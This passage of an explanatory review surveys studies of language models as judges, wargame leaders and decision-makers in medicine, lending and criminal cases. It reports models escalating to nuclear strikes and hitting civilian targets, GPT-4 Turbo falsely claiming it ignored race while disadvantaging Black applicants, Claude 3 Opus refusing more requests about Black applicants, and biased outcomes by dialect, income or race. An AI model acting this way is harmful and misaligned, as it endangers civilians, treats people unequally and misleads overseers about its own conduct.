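The judges had less than an hour, with no clerks to check their work and no colleagues to consult, so the 52 per cent is not an error rate for American courts. As in the kidney experiments, many runs of one model are not equivalent to many people.

Both cases also required a choice between two legal conclusions. A sentencing judge chooses a length of time, usually from a wide legal range, and must weigh the offender's character instead of ignoring it. A bail judge has to predict what someone will do if released, so the statute contains no correct answer to compare with the model's. The conflicts between measures of fairness would also apply.

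*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in the same two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study treats this as a sign that models can be more accurate, while accepting that nobody knows the correct sentence.

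However, closeness to an average is a weak test of accuracy. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. The average sentence is 6 years, and the judges differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that answers 5 years whatever the details of the case differs by only 1. If all five judges were too harsh, a model could score well by giving equally harsh sentences. Its consistency would still be of some benefit to defendants, whose sentences would no longer depend on which judge they got.

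Neither of Posner and Saran's studies audited models for discrimination. The files openly portrayed people as sympathetic or unsympathetic, which may have made it easy for a model to recognise those details as irrelevant. Less obvious details can still affect an answer. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a panel at which Carissa Chen reported on more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about the meaning of words. Telling a model that red is the best colour in the world influenced its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. Similarly, a model that ignores a drug dealer's occupation might react to a defendant's dialect, and only a test that varies dialect can reveal this. Posner and Saran also had the model decide alone, so their results cannot be used to predict how judges would use its advice. Researchers have since studied that question in Pakistan's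 courts.

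## Experiments: models in simulated wars and nuclear crises

Posner and Saran could compare GPT-4o with judges because judges had already decided the same appeal. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so there are no past decisions to compare with a model's. Armed forces study such conflicts with wargames, in which players act as leaders or commanders in an invented crisis. In several recent experiments, language models have replaced the human players.

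### Two experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model run all eight invented nations in each game. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose every nation's actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model summarised the consequences, and the nations received the summary before the next day. Some games opened with an invasion or a cyberattack, others with no conflict. The researchers ran each opening ten times with each of five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without preference training.

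The researchers scored each action by its severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over a whole game. In games with a peaceful opening, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and about 0.2 per cent of its actions were nuclear. Across all openings, GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them, whatever the opening.

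The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that preference training removes many of the most extreme choices. But GPT-4-Base was also worse at following instructions, which may explain some of its strikes. No people played this game, so the scores cannot show whether the models were more warlike than human players would have been.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a war game. In the human version, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first round, the teams set rules for when US forces could fire and whether they could use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese crews. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by writing out a discussion among six team members and then giving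 the team's decisions.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. Some of the differences made the models less aggressive. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon find targets automatically. Even teams of experts that had de-escalated in the first round turned aggressive in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the models.

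The models were worst at representing people who disagree. Their simulated advisers made short speeches and rarely contradicted each other, even when the researchers told the models to make them argue. Describing all the advisers as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the decisions, so a defence ministry could not have used these models to learn how a more hawkish government would behave.

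### A nuclear tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model first assessed the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement. It then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

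The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, described to them only in words. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their positions before the crisis, eleven used diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear. Each option had a hidden number, such as 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a single tactical strike on a military target and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

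Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving the choice one to three steps up the ladder. Only that model was told that the change was accidental.

The table shows how often each model reached four levels, as a percentage of the times it played:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
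| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| Threat against cities (850 or above) | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 7 | 14 |

### What "95 per cent" means

Most coverage of the tournament repeated a figure of 95 per cent, but reports differed on whether it referred to nuclear threats or nuclear use. Both match Payne's paper. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and in 95 per cent at least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use.

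The paper's label is slightly too strong. The full ladder in its appendix includes two threats above 450: targeting major cities while demanding surrender (850), and preparing a strategic strike as a last warning (950). Payne notes that on three occasions a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games in which nobody went on to use one, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent. The true figure is probably between 81 and 95 per cent.

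King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives the 95 per cent figure but also describes crossing the tactical threshold as "less common" than making threats. These statements are compatible because the 95 per cent figure counts every game in which either player crossed the threshold, while each model crossed it in 64 to 86 per cent of its own games.

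Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more frequent than it was. An average game had nearly 16 turns, with two choices on each, so one strike in about 31 choices was enough for the whole game to count as nuclear. The appendix lists 28 choices of 450 or above after which play continued. Even if both players had gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 choices, or about 11 per cent. That is still a lot of nuclear escalation, but it is a small minority of the models' choices.

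The models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Claude and Gemini discussed tactical strikes mainly as a means to an end. All three models treated first use as a serious step, but they treated the move to all-out war as the threshold that mattered most.

### Deadlines, accidents and concessions

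GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when games had deadlines. Nine games were open-ended, apart from a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 per cent of its open-ended appearances and in every one with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a tactical strike and won.

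Payne suggests that preference training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The model would have appeared cautious in a safety test without deadlines. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another, defeat would lead to the imprisonment or execution of the country's leaders. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

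Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725, a campaign of several tactical strikes, in another, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000, all-out nuclear war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that both games then ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 could not respond to the accidents. GPT-5.2 took an enormous risk, but these games don't show that it decided to destroy cities.

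Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponent when an escalation was unintended, but none ever did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. In a real crisis, calling the opponent to explain a mistake might be the most valuable thing a leader could do.

GPT-5.2 described its several tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and said they would avoid population centres. In another game, Gemini openly threatened population centres. GPT-5.2's stated concern for civilians is better than none, and it may have affected which option the model chose. But GPT-5.2 used the language of restraint to justify a nuclear campaign, which might reassure a commander who read only the justification.

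No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times (6.9 per cent of their choices). Payne calls this "somewhat alarming". The scoring explains at least part of it, because a player who conceded anything while the opponent did not would lose territory. The scoring also gave no credit for a trade, though real crises sometimes end with one. In 1962 the United States privately agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement over Cuba.

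### Choosing targets under the law of war

The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish between civilians and military targets, and never to attack civilians deliberately. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether three models followed this rule, using an adapted version of Rivera and colleagues' game. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played the game 30 times, controlling six invented nations through 14 turns of an air conflict. Each turn, a nation took up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, such as airbases, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. It also included five strikes on dual-use sites, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as railway stations and power plants.

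| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per game | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Games with any civilian strike | two-thirds | about one-third | one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per game | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Six nations could take up to 252 actions in a game, and civilian strikes made up less than 2 per cent of that maximum even for Llama 3.1. A player choosing at random would have ordered about 42 civilian strikes, so the models were plainly avoiding civilian targets most of the time. But nothing in the game required them to bomb a hospital, and the law does not excuse an army that bombs hospitals because it does so only rarely.

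The figures for dual-use sites are harder to interpret. Attacking a railway station can be lawful if it serves a military purpose and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The game gave no details about population, time of day or warnings, so the models could not have compared the two properly. Drinkall treats these strikes as a legal grey area, not as violations.

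Drinkall estimated how much harm a model would tolerate by giving each type of civilian or dual-use strike a casualty figure based on three real attacks of that type. The figures ran from 5 deaths for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The figures are rough, but the increase appeared in all three models, and a test that stopped after one decision would have missed it.

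Drinkall set the same conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The region made no significant difference to the number of strikes on civilian targets, but it made some difference to strikes on dual-use targets. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini 2.5 ordered 1.82 times as many of these in the Middle East and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe, while Llama 3.1 ordered 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe. With only ten games per model in each region, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no military officers played the game for comparison.

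### Simple changes that reduced escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful opening of the Rivera game with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and tried two remedies that need no technical training. One was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next token. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They ran each version ten times.

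| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to balance objectives against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of about 8 per cent. The instruction to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear strikes, which were already rare. Tension still rose during the games, but using either the lowest temperature or the de-escalation instruction lowered the final day's score by about 40 per cent.

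Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test, expecting a small model with little safety training to escalate quickly. But its original average of 6.37 was lower than the 9.78 that Rivera and colleagues recorded for GPT-4 from the same opening, and far below GPT-3.5's 20.87. The remedies may not work as well on a model that starts out more aggressive. Lowering the temperature makes a model's most probable choice more certain, so if that choice is a strike, the model will order it more reliably.

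Their scores also measured only escalation, not whether a nation had protected its people or achieved its aims, so a nation that gave in to every invader would have scored very well. If 50 words can make a model escalate less, other wording can presumably make it escalate more.

### Newer models, one decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the closest thing to a later replication. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model recommended one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and gave each model every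 prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in all.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) to 23 per cent (GLM-4.7) of their answers about escalation. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Of all the models, Gemini most often recommended actual nuclear use, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also most often recommended no escalation, in 58 per cent.

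These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because they are measured per decision rather than per game. A player who used nuclear weapons in 1.9 per cent of decisions, each independent of the others, would use them at least once in about 45 per cent of games with 31 decisions. Payne's models also faced an opponent who responded to every move, and they were playing for a score. A model that seems safe when it answers one question may not be safe over a long crisis.

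Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect prejudice about the country or a reasonable reading of its strategy, and the benchmark has no correct answers that would show which. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response.

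### Whether such games predict conduct

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames exist to study how people decide under pressure, and that games between models cannot do this because they provide data about models, not people. This is a strong argument against using Payne's results to forecast how a war between human leaders would go, but a weaker one against using them to judge whether a model would make a good adviser, since that is a question about models.

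Another objection is that nothing real is at stake. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences and never mentioned a simulation, but a model could easily guess that nations named Red and Purple were invented. Human players also know that nobody will die, so this objection matters less when comparing models with the experts in the Taiwan game than when comparing them with real presidents.

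Payne's game also rewarded winning, and sometimes rewarded nuclear use directly. Threats against cities gained little territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one to make such threats effective. In one scenario, the players read that the taboo on nuclear weapons "exists for good reason" but that they must consider all options. A model that escalated under these conditions may simply have been playing well. But the rules also allowed restraint. GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games under the same scoring and lost them. Claude began one first-strike game by returning its forces to their starting positions, because the warning of an enemy attack might have been wrong.

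The lack of human players is a more serious problem. Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with the fact that no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but the leaders who held back faced real consequences. People playing for territory points might have used tactical weapons too. Payne also suggests that luck may partly explain the long record of restraint. Only Lamparth and colleagues tested people and models on the same game, and they found similarities and differences that would have been hard to predict, but their game had no nuclear options.

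One possible explanation for the escalation is the text the models were trained on. Panda and Reddie point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. War fiction may add to the imbalance, because patient negotiation makes a less exciting ending. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar cause in 2024, but none of these experiments tested it by changing a model's training data. If this explanation is right, it is a reason to expect the same tendency in a model that advises a real defence ministry, because that model has learned from the same text.

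Training text cannot fully explain how the models behaved, since models probably trained on much the same books behaved very differently. GPT-5.2 was passive in open-ended games where Claude was aggressive. Llama 3.1 ordered almost four times as many strikes on civilian targets as Gemini 2.5. As Drinkall argues, an armed force that chooses between such models is also choosing how much risk to civilians it will accept.

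The models' recommendations changed with the framing of a scenario, such as a deadline, a frightening sentence or a different country. This is the best reason to doubt that percentages from these games would hold in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In the Taiwan game, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis.

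But the instability would also be a problem if models served as advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to draft the options than to give the order. In the August 2026 benchmark, all five runs of the same escalation prompt produced the same recommendation only 43 per cent of the time. A staff officer who has an hour to brief a minister and asks only once will not know whether asking again would have produced different advice.

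## Audits: the same case with a different patient, borrower or defendant

In the nuclear benchmark, models gave different advice to different countries, and it was unclear whether this reflected prejudice or reasonable strategic judgement. Counterfactual audits try to avoid this ambiguity by changing only a detail that should make no difference, such as a loan applicant's race or a patient's income.

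### How a paired comparison works

Economists used this method on people long before anyone tried it on a model. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered American job advertisements with invented CVs, using names such as Emily and Lakisha. An employer would notice the same CV arriving twice, so such experiments have to vary the CVs and compare averages. But a model that keeps no memory between requests can receive the same text twice with only the name changed.

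Let d be 1 if the model approves an application and 0 if it refuses. For n applications, each submitted once for a Black applicant and once for a white one, the audit's estimate is

effect = (1/n) × Σ [dᵢ(Black) − dᵢ(white)]

Suppose a bank audits a model with 1,000 pairs. The model approves both versions of 860 applications and refuses both versions of 50. It approves only the white version of 85 and only the Black version of 5. The effect is (5 − 85)/1,000, or 8 percentage points against Black applicants.

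An average can also hide unequal treatment. If the model had approved only the white version of 45 applications and only the Black version of another 45, the average effect would be zero even though the decision changed in 90 pairs. Some of those changes might be random, and an auditor can check for this by testing pairs with two names from the same group.

The auditor must also decide how to reveal the person's identity. A line reading "Race: Black" is unambiguous, but few loan files contain such a line, and it may alert the model that it is being tested. Names are more realistic, though they also suggest social class. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, add that models may differ in how strongly they connect a name with a race. A home town is usually a weaker hint. Dialect can suggest race, region and schooling at once, and it is harder to remove from a statement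 than a name is.

### Emergency patients

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes one of the largest medical audits, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

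According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary for clinicians, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients.

The size of these gaps depended heavily on the question. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier, smaller run with 500 cases, 23 backgrounds and a control version that gave no background. The models decided whether each patient was urgent, what tests to order, where to treat them and whether to assess their mental health. Across all nine models, being Black, homeless, Native American or transgender raised the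 urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gaps in mental health recommendations were much larger. GPT-4o was 73.3 per cent more likely to recommend an assessment for a homeless patient than for a control patient, and 40.6 per cent more likely for a transgender man.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a similar pattern in ten models' recommendations for patients with digestive complaints. Being Black and homeless multiplied the odds of being recommended a mental health assessment by 1.63, and having a low income multiplied them by 1.49. If a model recommended an assessment for 20 of every 100 control patients, multiplying the odds by 1.63 would mean it recommended one for about 29 of every 100 Black homeless patients.

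Some of these differences may be justified. In the earlier run, a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-mini, gave homeless patients a 13.6 per cent higher score for treatment intensity, which ranged from outpatient to intensive care. A doctor might well admit someone with pneumonia who would otherwise recover on the street. It is much harder to see why a patient's income should affect whether a head injury needs a scan. More care can also do harm, because unnecessary procedures carry risks and a psychiatric label can distract doctors from a physical illness.

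The comparison with the control version is also hard to interpret. Doctors don't usually mention that a patient with stomach pain is bisexual unless they think it matters, so a model may treat the label as medically relevant. That would still be a fault in a hospital whose software adds such details to every record, but it would be a different fault from prejudice against bisexual people.

A study from UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas tested language models on real emergency records, which, unlike invented cases, show what happened to the patients. Philip Jarrett and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 as *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers took records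 from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts and paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival. They then asked three open-source models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should be seen first. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models identified the higher-risk patient at a rate well above chance.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the researchers then added single details to the records, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made the model switch its choice away from that patient in up to 9.4 per cent of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5 per cent. These are the worst results across the models and hospitals,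 so typical effects were smaller. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

Stigmatising wording did 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more damage than neutral wording. But the two wordings did not always describe the same facts. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", and a doctor should respond differently to someone who injected heroin that day. Another contrasted a patient with several chronic conditions with one who had made 17 visits in a year. Part of the effect may therefore come from the different facts rather than the stigma. The result is worrying because the models became worse at finding the patient who was about to deteriorate.

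A hospital cannot simply delete these details, because a psychiatric history may reveal a medicine that interacts with the treatment. Black and white patients may also get unequal results even though race itself had no consistent effect. If nurses are quicker to describe Black patients as frequent visitors than white patients with the same number of visits, a model that reacts to the phrase will pass on the nurses' bias.

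### Mortgage applicants

Lending offers a cleaner test because American law prohibits lenders from basing decisions on race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022. Each version labelled the applicant Black or white and gave a credit score, the standard American measure of how reliably someone repays debt, of 640, 715 or 790. Everything else stayed the same, including income, loan size and house value. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then recommended approval or refusal and chose an interest rate for each of the 6,000 applications.

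GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same file. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Bowen and colleagues compared the approval gap with the effect of credit scores. A 61-point rise in the score increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so labelling an applicant Black had the same effect as lowering their score by about 120 points (8.5/4.3 × 61).

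That figure describes GPT-4 Turbo alone. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the average was about 52 points. Three of the eight showed no clear gap in approvals, including Llama 3 8B, which approved everyone. But all eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Testing only approvals can therefore miss unequal treatment if a model approves nearly everyone.

Claude 3 Opus discriminated in a different way. It answered almost every request about a white applicant but only 74 per cent of those about a Black applicant. When it refused, it often replied that race should play no part in lending. A bank using it would have left some Black applicants waiting for a decision. When it did answer, its approval rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants.

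The disadvantage was greater for riskier loans, so an audit that used only strong applications would have found much smaller gaps. For applicants with a credit score of about 654, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap grew to 13.3 points and its interest rate gap to 0.47 points. On an average mortgage of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 more over 30 years than a white borrower with the same file. High debts relative to income widened the approval gap to about 15 points.

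Race had a weaker effect when the application only hinted at it:

| Comparison | Fewer approvals (percentage points) | Higher interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant labelled Black, not white | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Distinctively Black name, not white name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| Home in the state's city with the largest share of Black residents, not the smallest | no significant difference | 0.06 |

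The name result is closer to how a bank would use a model, because a customer service system routinely receives names but seldom a statement of race. By the same conversion as before, 1.3 points is equivalent to about 18 points of credit score. That penalty is much smaller than the headline figure, but a white applicant with the same finances would not face it.

A bank might ask a model whether it discriminates before relying on it. When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo this question, it falsely replied that it used objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics, as the law requires.

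The researchers then repeated all 6,000 applications with the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared at every credit score, and the interest rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. White applicants' approval rate hardly changed, so the model had not closed the gap by refusing more of them. Telling the model to comply with fair lending laws removed only about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the interest rate gap.

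It's encouraging that one sentence had such a large effect, but Bowen and colleagues tested it on applications that stated the applicant's race, and a bank could have solved that problem by leaving race out. They did not test whether the sentence would remove the penalty for a Black name, which is harder to keep out of a conversation with a customer. They tested it only on GPT-4 Turbo, and suggest that banks measure the gap, try a correction and measure again rather than assume that the same words will work everywhere.

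### Defendants and dialect

Courts handle a lot of text in defendants' own words, such as police interviews, letters and phone messages. "I be at my cousin house on Fridays" and "I'm usually at my cousin's house on Fridays" give the same alibi. The first is in African American English, in which "be" can mark something a person does regularly.

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that dialect affected models' verdicts. They gave models statements in African American English or Standard American English and asked them to decide verdicts and sentences for the hypothetical speakers. The models convicted speakers of African American English more often, and more often chose a death sentence over life imprisonment for them. A real trial would not rest on an unrelated remark alone, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model would get a real case wrong. But the remarks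 had no bearing on guilt, so there was no legal justification for treating the two groups of speakers differently.

Hofmann's team also found that models gave more favourable responses when race was stated than when dialect implied it. Developers may have trained models to describe Black people favourably without removing a bias against the dialect some of them speak. An audit of a sentencing tool that changed only the defendant's stated race could miss this bias. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so the result is now mainly useful as a guide to what audits should test.

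Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada have since tested a wider range of English (*Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, Dalhousie News, 2026). They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten models with publicly available weights judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The researchers measured how strongly each model relied on words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", or "shady" and "unstable", and collected over half a million scores.

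A model that marks down African American English might be reacting to race or to the dialect's low prestige. Earlier studies confused these two explanations, and the Nigerian varieties help to separate them. A model reacting only to prestige should mark down Nigerian Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English, which is a formal variety, while one reacting only to race should mark down both. Abdullah and Orji found that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

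Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect, because the sentences mean the same thing. That is true, but a dialect also suggests a level of formality, and a landlord's model might give slang a lower score no matter who writes it. A version in very informal white American English would help test this. The scores also measure word associations, and a model could associate a dialect with "unstable" but still accept the tenant.

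These experiments show why the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact is hard to apply to language. A model that penalises a dialect applies the same rule to everyone who uses it, which looks like disparate impact. But if the model penalises the dialect because it is associated with Black speakers, the dialect is a proxy for race, which is much closer to disparate treatment. A defendant would find it almost impossible to prove which had happened.

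The evidence is thinnest in criminal justice, where neither of these experiments gives figures for a leading model of late 2026. A similar gap exists in medicine, where patients now describe their symptoms to models directly. *The Medium is the Message*, by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, examines how clinically irrelevant features of a message change the treatment that models recommend.

### Audits that found favouritism or no gap

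Some audits have found models favouring the groups that discrimination usually harms. Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve an insurance claim. They used a model to help write the cases and left blanks for the person's age, race and gender. In some settings, Claude 2.0 was more likely to recommend a good outcome for women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely to recommend one for older people. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to consider how to avoid discrimination before deciding, greatly reduced both kinds of difference.

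The test cases had faults. The analysis treated "yes" as the good outcome for the person concerned, but *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that "yes" was not the good outcome in two cases. One asked whether to suspend someone's account permanently, so a model that said "yes" more often for Black account holders would have seemed to favour them. Human raters had checked only 29 of the 70 cases. The later paper excluded five cases in all, too few to explain the whole pattern, but anyone who reuses the test should leave them out.

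Vohra and Ravikiran's September 2026 audit covers the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency triage, and paired each profile with 40 names chosen to suggest different races and genders. Five models rated the profiles on a scale from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race showed a statistically significant gap after correction for multiple tests.

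The hiring results are precise enough to be reassuring. The models shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with white names (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.5 percentage points less to 0.2 more). They rated Black names 0.047 points higher, a trivial difference even if real. For loan and triage rankings, however, the audit could not rule out a penalty as large as the biggest one found in the study that prompted it.

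A study can also find no significant gap because it is too small to detect one. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool with 60 invented cases and 960 requests. The tool recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary for 17.0 per cent of Black patients and 14.3 per cent of white patients. The difference was not significant, but the data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. In one case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, the tool underestimated the urgency in four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a white patient, but these numbers are too small to prove bias or rule it out.

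*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports an audit with 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave female patients a better prognosis than male patients. The difference was highly statistically significant, but it was only 0.043 points on a five-point scale, so a dentist would hardly ever notice it.

### Why the results conflict

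The 2024 and 2026 audits may have reached different results because newer models are fairer, or because the audits used different methods. Vohra and Ravikiran cite work by Gao and colleagues in which the direction of bias reversed between older and newer models, so training clearly matters. But Bowen's team found its largest gap when it stated race, while Vohra and Ravikiran used only names, which had a much smaller effect in Bowen's study too. These two audits therefore don't show how GPT-5.6 Terra would treat a mortgage application that stated the applicant's race.

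The form of the question may also affect the result. In Lukk's study of charitable aid, models gave minority applicants higher ratings when given one request at a time, but ranked some of them lower when given several together. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. Their ranking test allowed ties and Lukk's did not, which could explain some of the difference. They also reran Lukk's charity cases on the newer models, and the results pointed in the same directions as Lukk's but were too uncertain to confirm them.

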